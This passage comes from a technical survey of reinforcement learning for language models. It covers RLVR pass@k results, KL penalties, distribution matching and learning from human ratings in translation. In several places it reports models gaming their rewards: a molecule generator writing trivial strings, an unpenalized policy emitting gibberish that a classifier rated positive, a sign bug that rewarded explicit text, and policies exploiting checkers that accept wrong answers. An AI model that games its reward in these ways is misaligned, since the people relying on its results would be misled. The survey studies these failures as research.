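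Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in nearly every comparison, across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The next table shows how the results of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems.

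| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still had the higher pass@k when k was large.

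Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models' output. Part of their evidence is that a starting model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. In their tests, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions clearly beat its starting model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem), so the network was capable of learning to solve more problems.

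Yue's team explains that the number of possible texts is enormous and the pretrained model determines which ones are ever sampled in training. Text that the model is unlikely to produce is mostly nonsense and gets no reward, so training reinforces what the model already tends to write. Choshen and colleagues had given much the same explanation in 2019. Yue's team cites neither them nor Kiegeland and Kreutzer, although it does cite *Back to Basics*, which Kreutzer co-wrote, as the source of RLOO. Yue's team rediscovered the explanation, but also found that training makes some correct solutions rarer, whereas Choshen's team had expected unlikely text to stay unlikely.

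### Longer training

One reply is that the training runs were too short. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments covered only one domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, uses a KL penalty to limit the policy's drift from a reference model, and regularly resets that reference so the policy can keep changing.

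Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL's models with their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, drawing 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. The starting model solved 175 that the ProRL model never solved, and both models solved 2,388.

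Chance explains some of this movement. If a model solves a question about once in n attempts, n samples will include a success only 63% of the time, so the same model tested twice would appear to gain some questions and lose others. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses were more than three times as common. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in all eight models they tested, though the difference was small in several.

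The results varied a lot between tasks:

- On a hard version of graph coloring, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question with 2,048 attempts.
- On a task about counting legs, ProRL was ahead by 28% to 4% with one attempt and behind by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On three other tasks, including a different version of graph coloring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples shown.

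Longer training can therefore bring some new problems within reach, but it did not reverse the overall pattern.

Either model could still solve a problem it "never solved", because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. A model that fails in all 1,024 samples could still have a success rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly states that standard training cannot extend to outputs with an initial probability of exactly zero, but that how much this limits a model in practice depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

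In one comparison, supervised training improved a model's results with many attempts, while reinforcement learning on the same problems worsened them. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once on written solutions and once with DAPO. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised training 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised training reached 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%, compared with 63.2% for the starting model.

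### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen's team replied differently, arguing that pass@k credits the starting model for lucky guesses. A model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024, but showed no improvement on Minerva.

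Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions reason correctly. Those solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27 and its standard deviation 0.44, so correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.42 and faulty reasoning −0.16. This explains why correct reasoning becomes more frequent once the model samples it, but the effect doesn't occur if the model never samples any.

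The CoT-Pass@K results depend on the judge, which Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found to be unreliable in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. The third judge, which Wen's team used, also accepted most solutions with a wrong final answer.

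The new measure lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, including Wen's starting model, but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. So the judges rejected many of the older models' solutions, though perhaps not because the reasoning was faulty.

Other evidence suggests that guessing explains only a small part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that each model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

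Wen's team points to AceReason, a model that improved pass@k on a programming benchmark with up to 1,024 attempts. But when Wu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter AceReason model on a wider set of tasks, it solved 28 questions that its starting model had not and failed 56 that the starting model had solved.

### Training too long on solved problems

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted that pass@k falls but disputed what the fall means. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A small increase in p raises this by

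$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much. For k = 256, the factor is 198 when p is 0.1%, 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is one in eight. Training usually samples 8 or 16 answers per problem, so a problem that yields even one correct answer probably has nothing left to add to pass@256. More training on it still concentrates the model's output on a few solutions, which can cost the model its rare successes elsewhere.

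Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. The share of the training signal coming from problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable.

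Chen's team then trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the difficult benchmarks, even though these samples contained no correct answers to reinforce. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but the team gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so training made the wrong answers less likely.

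In a single-token model, penalizing one token would hardly help a rare right answer. The penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to other common tokens. The improvement probably came through the network's shared parameters, which Choshen's simulation left out.

The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives the most weight to problems with no successes and drops problems with many. The table compares BBG with the starting model and with REINFORCE.

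| Benchmark | Pass@1, start | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, start | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG avoided the losses while keeping most of the gain in pass@1, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause the decline. The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is weaker. Only AIME 2025 shows a clear gain at 256 attempts, and ten points on that test is three problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

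### Building new solutions from familiar steps

A model may also reach a rare solution by getting better at the steps that make it up. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds complex reasoning this way, by training on smaller tasks that the model can already solve. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 15,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success. If training on easier problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 43% of the time.

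Whether this is a new ability or a better use of old ones depends partly on how we define a new ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats earlier experiments as evidence that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is still unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that did not measurably contribute to reasoning early in training but clearly did by the end, and took this as evidence of new reasoning behaviors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changes a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies looked at different things,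 so both could be right. Even if an internal feature is new, the starting model might have been able to reach the same answers by another route.

### Single words and whole solutions

A whole solution can be very unlikely without containing a single unlikely word, so the translation and reasoning results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a solution has 20 points where the model chooses between two equally probable words, and everything else is certain. The model writes that exact solution about once in a million attempts, yet the right word never ranks below second. Choshen's simulation would predict that reinforcement learning can promote each of those words, so a rare solution can become much more likely without contradicting the rank results.

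Choshen and colleagues also assumed that only one token was correct in each context, because translation systems usually train against a single reference. But a checker accepts any solution that reaches the right answer. If a problem has 1,000 correct solutions, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the model has a 10% chance of solving it on each try, and at least one of 16 samples will usually be correct.

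Starting models have also become much stronger. The Qwen model in Yue's experiment solved 10% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt, but about two thirds of them when given 256 attempts. Training could therefore reinforce correct answers to most of the problems, including many that the model usually got wrong.

The early pessimism was therefore right about the narrow case where a single correct word starts low in the ranking and training has no baseline and little exploration. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results in a new domain show that it was too broad a judgement on reinforcement learning for translation. Later work gives more support to the claim that success depends on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites a 2025 proof by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model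 already gives reasonable probability to the desired outputs. For a reasoning model, though, a reasonable probability can mean solving a problem once in a hundred attempts, which is a much weaker requirement than ranking the right word second.

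## Staying close to the starting model

A starting model that writes good text can lose that ability in training, because a plain reward objective preserves grammar and variety only if the reward measures them. For this reason, training on ROUGE alone produced unreadable fragments. Before RLHF, some researchers tried to prevent this by continuing to train on human-written text alongside the reward, and others penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model.

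### Mixing the reward with likelihood training

Google's translation team gave the likelihood term in its objective a weight of 0.017. Paulus and colleagues cite that work as a precedent for their summarization loss:

$$L=\gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{ML}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" combined a ROUGE reward with likelihood training, on the reasoning that likelihood training on summaries amounts to training a language model, which captures readability better than ROUGE does. The combination produced more readable summaries than either objective alone. On New York Times articles, it scored slightly lower than the pure reward on ROUGE-1 (47.03 compared with 47.22) and slightly higher on ROUGE-2.

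In self-critical training, the reward term multiplies each token's gradient by the difference between two ROUGE scores. If that difference is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weight on likelihood is 0.0016, the reward term counts about 30 times as much per token as the likelihood term. But the reward term's direction changes from sample to sample, so much of it cancels out, whereas the likelihood term always pushes towards the human summary. This may be why such a small weight on likelihood was enough.

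The method requires human-written outputs for the task. It also discourages bad text only indirectly. Raising the probability of human sentences leaves less probability for everything else, but the likelihood term is never computed on text the model writes.

### Sequence Tutor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, wanted to improve a generator with rules that they knew to be incomplete. They objected that MIXER and similar methods use likelihood training only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrites. Their alternative came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a given way of acting, the prior policy. They used a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the prior policy π₀ and trained a second copy, π, to maximize

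$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A smaller c gives the reward more weight.

In the main experiment, a recurrent network learned to predict the next note of melodies from 30,000 songs. The reward came from rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs, with a penalty of 100 for repeating a note excessively. Jaques and colleagues compared three algorithms that learn the value of each possible next note. Ψ-learning and G-learning use the objective above, while the simpler Q-learning version adds the note's log-probability under the prior policy to the reward. The table gives averages over 100,000 melodies from each model.

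| Measure | Starting model | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the keynote | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |

In 192 paired comparisons, listeners rated the melodies of all three trained models significantly higher than the starting model's.

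Jaques and colleagues also trained a control on the rules alone. The prior policy gave this model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 options. All three models trained with the prior policy scored higher, so they had kept some of what the network learned from real songs. But the listeners did not rate the control, so the study does not show that keeping it made the music more pleasant.

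The second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. Training raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8% and made them easier to synthesize, but their drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues had noticed that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the molecule "N" or long chains of carbon, so they penalized both. The trained model still favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because the starting model already gave carbon a high probability. Staying close to the starting model gives little protection against an exploit that the starting model is already likely to produce.

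### Dialogue and language drift

Jaques and other colleagues applied KL control to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Their system learned from a fixed set of conversations and could not try new replies during training. A network that predicts rewards may then greatly overestimate the rewards for replies missing from the data, with no new experience to correct it. KL control kept the replies close to the data, and the researchers found it critical to good performance. They also warned that exploiting the reward could make a chatbot worse, because the true reward for a conversation is unknown.

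Other researchers who trained models to cooperate by exchanging messages met a similar problem, which they called language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game in which one model translated a sentence into an intermediate language, a second model translated the result into a third language, and the reward depended only on the final translation. Without constraints, the intermediate text drifted away from natural language and became repetitive. Rewarding text to which a language model assigned high probability made the models overuse common grammatical words. Adding a reward for messages that matched an image of the scene gave the best results and preserved meaning as well as syntax.

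A language model alone cannot ensure that words keep their meanings, because a fluent message may be wrong. In a toy game from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), the receiving agent sometimes identified the right object from an incorrect message, so the two agents could succeed while their words lost their usual meanings. The paper's remedy was to train a copy of the agent on the task for a while, train the original to imitate the copy's messages, and repeat.

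### The optimum of the penalized objective

Papers on RLHF usually multiply the Sequence Tutor objective by c and call that constant β:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The best policy has a simple form. Multiply each output's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

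To see why this is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the starting model produces one output with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, and only the first earns a reward, of 1.

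| β | Factor for the rewarded output | Its probability at the optimum | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Without the penalty, shifting probability from one to the other would not change the objective. An output that starts 10,000 times less probable than another becomes equally probable if its reward is higher by β ln 10,000, or about 9.2β. But the formula describes the result of perfect training, and actual training may never sample an output that rare.

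Jaques and colleagues had already derived a version of the formula for single tokens. Ziegler's team stated it for whole texts without a derivation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) note this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and give a short proof similar to the one above.

### The penalty in RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalized objective from Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers but maximized it with PPO. They say the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

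The penalty on a text y can be split in two:

$$-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\beta\ln\pi_0(y)-\beta\ln\pi(y)$$

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the first part as a reward for fluency and the second as an entropy bonus. In the two-output example with no other reward, the first part alone would make the model always choose the output that started at 0.9, and the second alone would make the two outputs equally likely. Together they give the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

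Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty in a test that used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. The policy produced the same string for three different story openings, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied. The classifier rated the output of both policies 99.97% positive on average. An entropy bonus therefore cannot replace the fluency part of the penalty. The overused grammatical words in the translation game suggest that a fluency reward alone is not enough either.

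The strength of the penalty, β, was hard to set. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler's team therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training, by at most 2% at a time. The target for positive fiction was a KL divergence of 10. At that distance, a typical 24-token continuation is about 22,000 times more probable under the tuned model than under the original, a factor of about 1.5 per token.

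They also estimated the best possible policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. The tuned policy was still well short of that optimum after two million training samples, the number used in the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves from the starting model therefore depends on training length as well as on β.

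A programming error showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent but does little to make it good. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the error turned into high rewards. While the researchers slept, the model learned to continue any opening with fluent, sexually explicit text.

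OpenAI brought back a likelihood term in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. RLHF had lowered the model's performance on some standard language tests, so OpenAI kept the KL penalty and also trained the model on text from its pretraining data. This worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. The method resembles that of Paulus's team, but it used general text instead of reference outputs and was meant to preserve abilities that the reward did not cover.

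### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution and updates it on evidence. The starting model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each output. In the example with β = 0.5, the prior odds of the rewarded output are 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies them by 7.4, which gives odds of 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%.

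Training then searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to this updated distribution. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for agents whose weights are inaccessible, repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

The Bayesian view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the target is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues note that this holds even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They concede that one might want only the best output for translation or summarization, but argue that a full distribution also indicates how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable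 output is often poor.

They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL penalty, and that some methods that match a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that matching the target explains the success of RLHF, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. The first claim has held up less well, since many reasoning models have improved a great deal without a penalty. Those models often lose variety, as the theory would predict, but they have not generally collapsed into gibberish.

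Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives little help in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in some RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to an explicit penalty, because training begins at the starting model and moves away gradually. PPO also limits how far each step can move the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. It mentions evidence that the penalties raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the true reward.

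### Choosing the target distribution directly

If RLHF aims at a target distribution, researchers can choose that distribution directly. To stop a chatbot from swearing, they can set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescale the rest, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. They can also require that half of all generated texts mention women. An ordinary reward cannot express this requirement, because it scores one text at a time and the requirement applies to the whole set.

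Korbak and colleagues compared such methods with penalized reinforcement learning. Both minimize a KL divergence between the policy π and a target distribution π*, but in opposite directions. Penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π‖π*), which mainly penalizes the policy for writing text that is improbable under the target. The method they studied, distributional policy gradients, minimizes KL(π*‖π), which mainly penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to text that is likely under the target.

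Their gradient estimates were as noisy as those of REINFORCE, so they used the same remedy, a baseline. The best-known baseline for REINFORCE is the average reward, which changes with the policy. Here the equivalent is Z, the total used to normalize the target. Z stays fixed throughout training, so it is easier to estimate accurately. With the baseline, models met the requirements better, needed fewer samples and trained more stably on small batches.

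### Why RLVR recipes dropped the penalty

Several RLVR recipes of 2025 removed the KL penalty. The DAPO paper argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so holding it back made little sense. The Dr. GRPO paper argued that a reward model is reliable only near its training data, while a program that checks answers is reliable everywhere. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation of running the starting model alongside the policy. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the 2025 practice and sets β to zero.

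A checker also provides some of the coherence that Ziegler's team needed the penalty for, because gibberish seldom ends in the right answer. But it doesn't reward variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a very small positive β, the penalized optimum solves the problem almost every time and keeps the two methods in their original ratio, at about 90% and 10%. If β is zero, any split between them is equally good, including one in which the second method disappears. Sampling noise tends to narrow the distribution, and nothing in the objective then prevents that loss.

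### Evidence from 2026 on the cost

Huang and colleagues compared their conditional KL penalty with an ordinary penalty and with no penalty. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. After 20 passes through the data, the model trained without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training set, but its performance collapsed on much harder ones. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, although from only one small model and one training set. The model trained with the conditional penalty generalized better to the harder problems than one trained with an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

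Another option is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as ProRL does. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the first round multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again:

$$\pi_2(y)\propto\pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

Two rounds at β = 0.5 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25. In the two-output example, the probability of the rewarded output reaches 86%.

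*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number. Both have the same optimum in theory, but resets performed better in practice. The schedule still clearly improved on a fixed β, and resets also beat a weaker penalty applied from the start. The proposed explanation is that each reset ties the policy to a region, found in the previous round, where the reward model is reliable. The experiments used RLHF, so the benefit may be smaller with an accurate checker.

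Checkers also make mistakes, which weakens the argument that RLVR doesn't need the penalty. But the penalty only partly solves this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, not in which direction. If the starting model seldom exploits the checker and the policy stays very close to that model, exploitation remains rare.

A looser penalty gives much less protection. Suppose a starting model gives a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. At β = 0.5, the optimal model gives correct answers 43% of the time and accepted wrong answers 4.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, the figures are 91% and 9.1%. Huang's conditional penalty has the same weakness, because it preserves the relative probabilities of all accepted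 answers, correct or not.

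## Learning from human ratings in translation and dialogue

Human judges make mistakes as well, and unlike a program they may score the same text differently on different days. Before RLHF, translation researchers studied how well a system can learn from such scores. They imagined a service whose users see one translation and rate it. The system receives that rating, but no correct translation and no ratings of alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, because a gambler only finds out what the chosen machine pays.

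### One translation, one score

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained an older kind of translation system, which ranks candidate translations by a weighted sum of their features. The system samples a candidate and receives a loss between 0 and 1. It then moves its weights away from the features that distinguish that candidate from the average one, in proportion to the loss. For this kind of model, the update is the same as REINFORCE.

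The simulated user's feedback was a BLEU score, computed against a reference that the system never saw. Adapting a system trained on European Parliament debates to news commentary raised BLEU from 25.8 to 27.1, while a system trained on news translations reached 28.5. Another method, which asks the user to compare two translations, reached 27.3 but needs twice as much feedback.

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied bandit learning to neural networks, with larger gains. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on news commentary and from 24.4 to 30.2 on transcribed talks. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline accounted for 1.2 and 1.7 points of these gains, respectively. On news, fine-tuning on reference translations reached 33.3, but it lowered the score on the original parliamentary text by 4.7 points, compared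 with 1.9 for bandit learning.

The news result took about 755,000 simulated scores. Few services could collect that many careful ratings from people, and human ratings would also be much less consistent than BLEU scores.

### Simulated raters

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, examined the consistency problem by distorting BLEU to resemble human ratings. They rounded scores to a few levels, as star ratings do. They added random variation modeled on 7,200 translations, each rated by several paid workers. A translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person. They also raised the scores, which lie between 0 and 1, to a power above 1 to imitate harsh raters or below 1 to imitate generous ones.

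Without distortion, one pass of training raised average sentence-level BLEU by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English. The table shows how much of these gains remained with distortion.

| Distortion | Little or no effect | Clear harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | No loss with six or more levels | Smaller gains with fewer levels, though even two levels brought some improvement |
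| Random variation | No loss at 20% of the human variance | About 30% of the gain lost at the full human variance |
| Harsh or generous raters | At least 90% of the gain kept in most settings | Up to 35% of the gain lost with very harsh raters |

The very harsh raters hurt training because raising a score of 0.3 to the fourth power reduces it to 0.008, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

Random variation is less harmful than it looks because it averages out. If ε is an error with a mean of zero that does not depend on the text, then

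$$\mathbb{E}[(r+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]=\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

The errors make each update noisier but leave the average update unchanged, so more ratings can make up for them.

The simulation left out a more serious error, in which raters consistently reward something other than quality. Rounding can produce ties and the powers can squeeze scores together, but neither reverses the order of two translations, and the random errors have no preferred direction. So none of the simulated raters preferred worse translations on average. If real raters have such a bias, collecting more ratings only teaches it to the system more reliably.

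### Five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) next studied real raters in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They asked 16 students to rate 800 German–English translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others to choose the better translation in each of 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

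| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After dropping the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Of raters with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge than single translations. That conclusion is too strong, because the two figures come from small groups of raters who passed different consistency thresholds, and the unfiltered figures are almost equal. The students themselves found comparisons slightly easier. Still, the experiment does not support the common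 assumption that comparisons are more reliable, even though the researchers deliberately picked pairs that differed in quality.

Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores for RLHF. In a footnote, they explain that people in early experiments struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. They published no agreement figures for absolute scores, so their choice rests on informal evidence. Their explanation does not directly contradict the translation study, because a five-point scale is not fine-grained.

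Their comparisons were no more reliable than the students'. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, which is roughly 0.47 after correcting for chance, (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25). The same correction gives only 0.17 to 0.28 for agreement between the researchers and the hired labelers. OpenAI's 77% agreement on two-way choices in 2020, with closer supervision, corresponds to 0.54. The tasks and measures differ, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but who does the rating and how carefully they do it seem to matter more than the form of the question.

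### A reward estimator from 800 translations

Kreutzer's team then trained a network to predict the human judgements, so that it could score any number of new translations. The network learned to predict a number when trained on the ratings, and to predict which translation people would prefer when trained on the comparisons. For the comparisons, the team used the same kind of formula as later RLHF reward models. It took this formula from work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, which Ziegler's team also followed.

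| Training | BLEU on transcribed talks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 rated translations | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on simulated ratings of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

Replacing human ratings with clean simulated ones gained only 0.1 BLEU, while unlimited scores gained more than four points. Having only 800 rated translations was therefore a much bigger problem than inconsistency in the ratings. To keep the estimator from overfitting, the team added 90,000 translations from another domain, scored with BLEU, and drew four fifths of its training examples from them.

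Comparisons may have done worse partly because of the baseline. A comparison shows which of two translations of a sentence is better, but not whether both are good or both are bad. Adding a constant to all the estimator's scores for one sentence therefore doesn't change its predictions of which translation is better. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average over different sentences, which leaves these arbitrary constants in the reward as noise. A baseline computed from other samples for the same prompt, as in RLOO, cancels them, so the disadvantage may not apply to recent RLHF.

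The team also expected the estimator to be unreliable on unfamiliar text, so they sampled at a temperature of 0.5 to keep translations close to the model's best guesses. Ziegler's team later used a KL penalty for a similar purpose.

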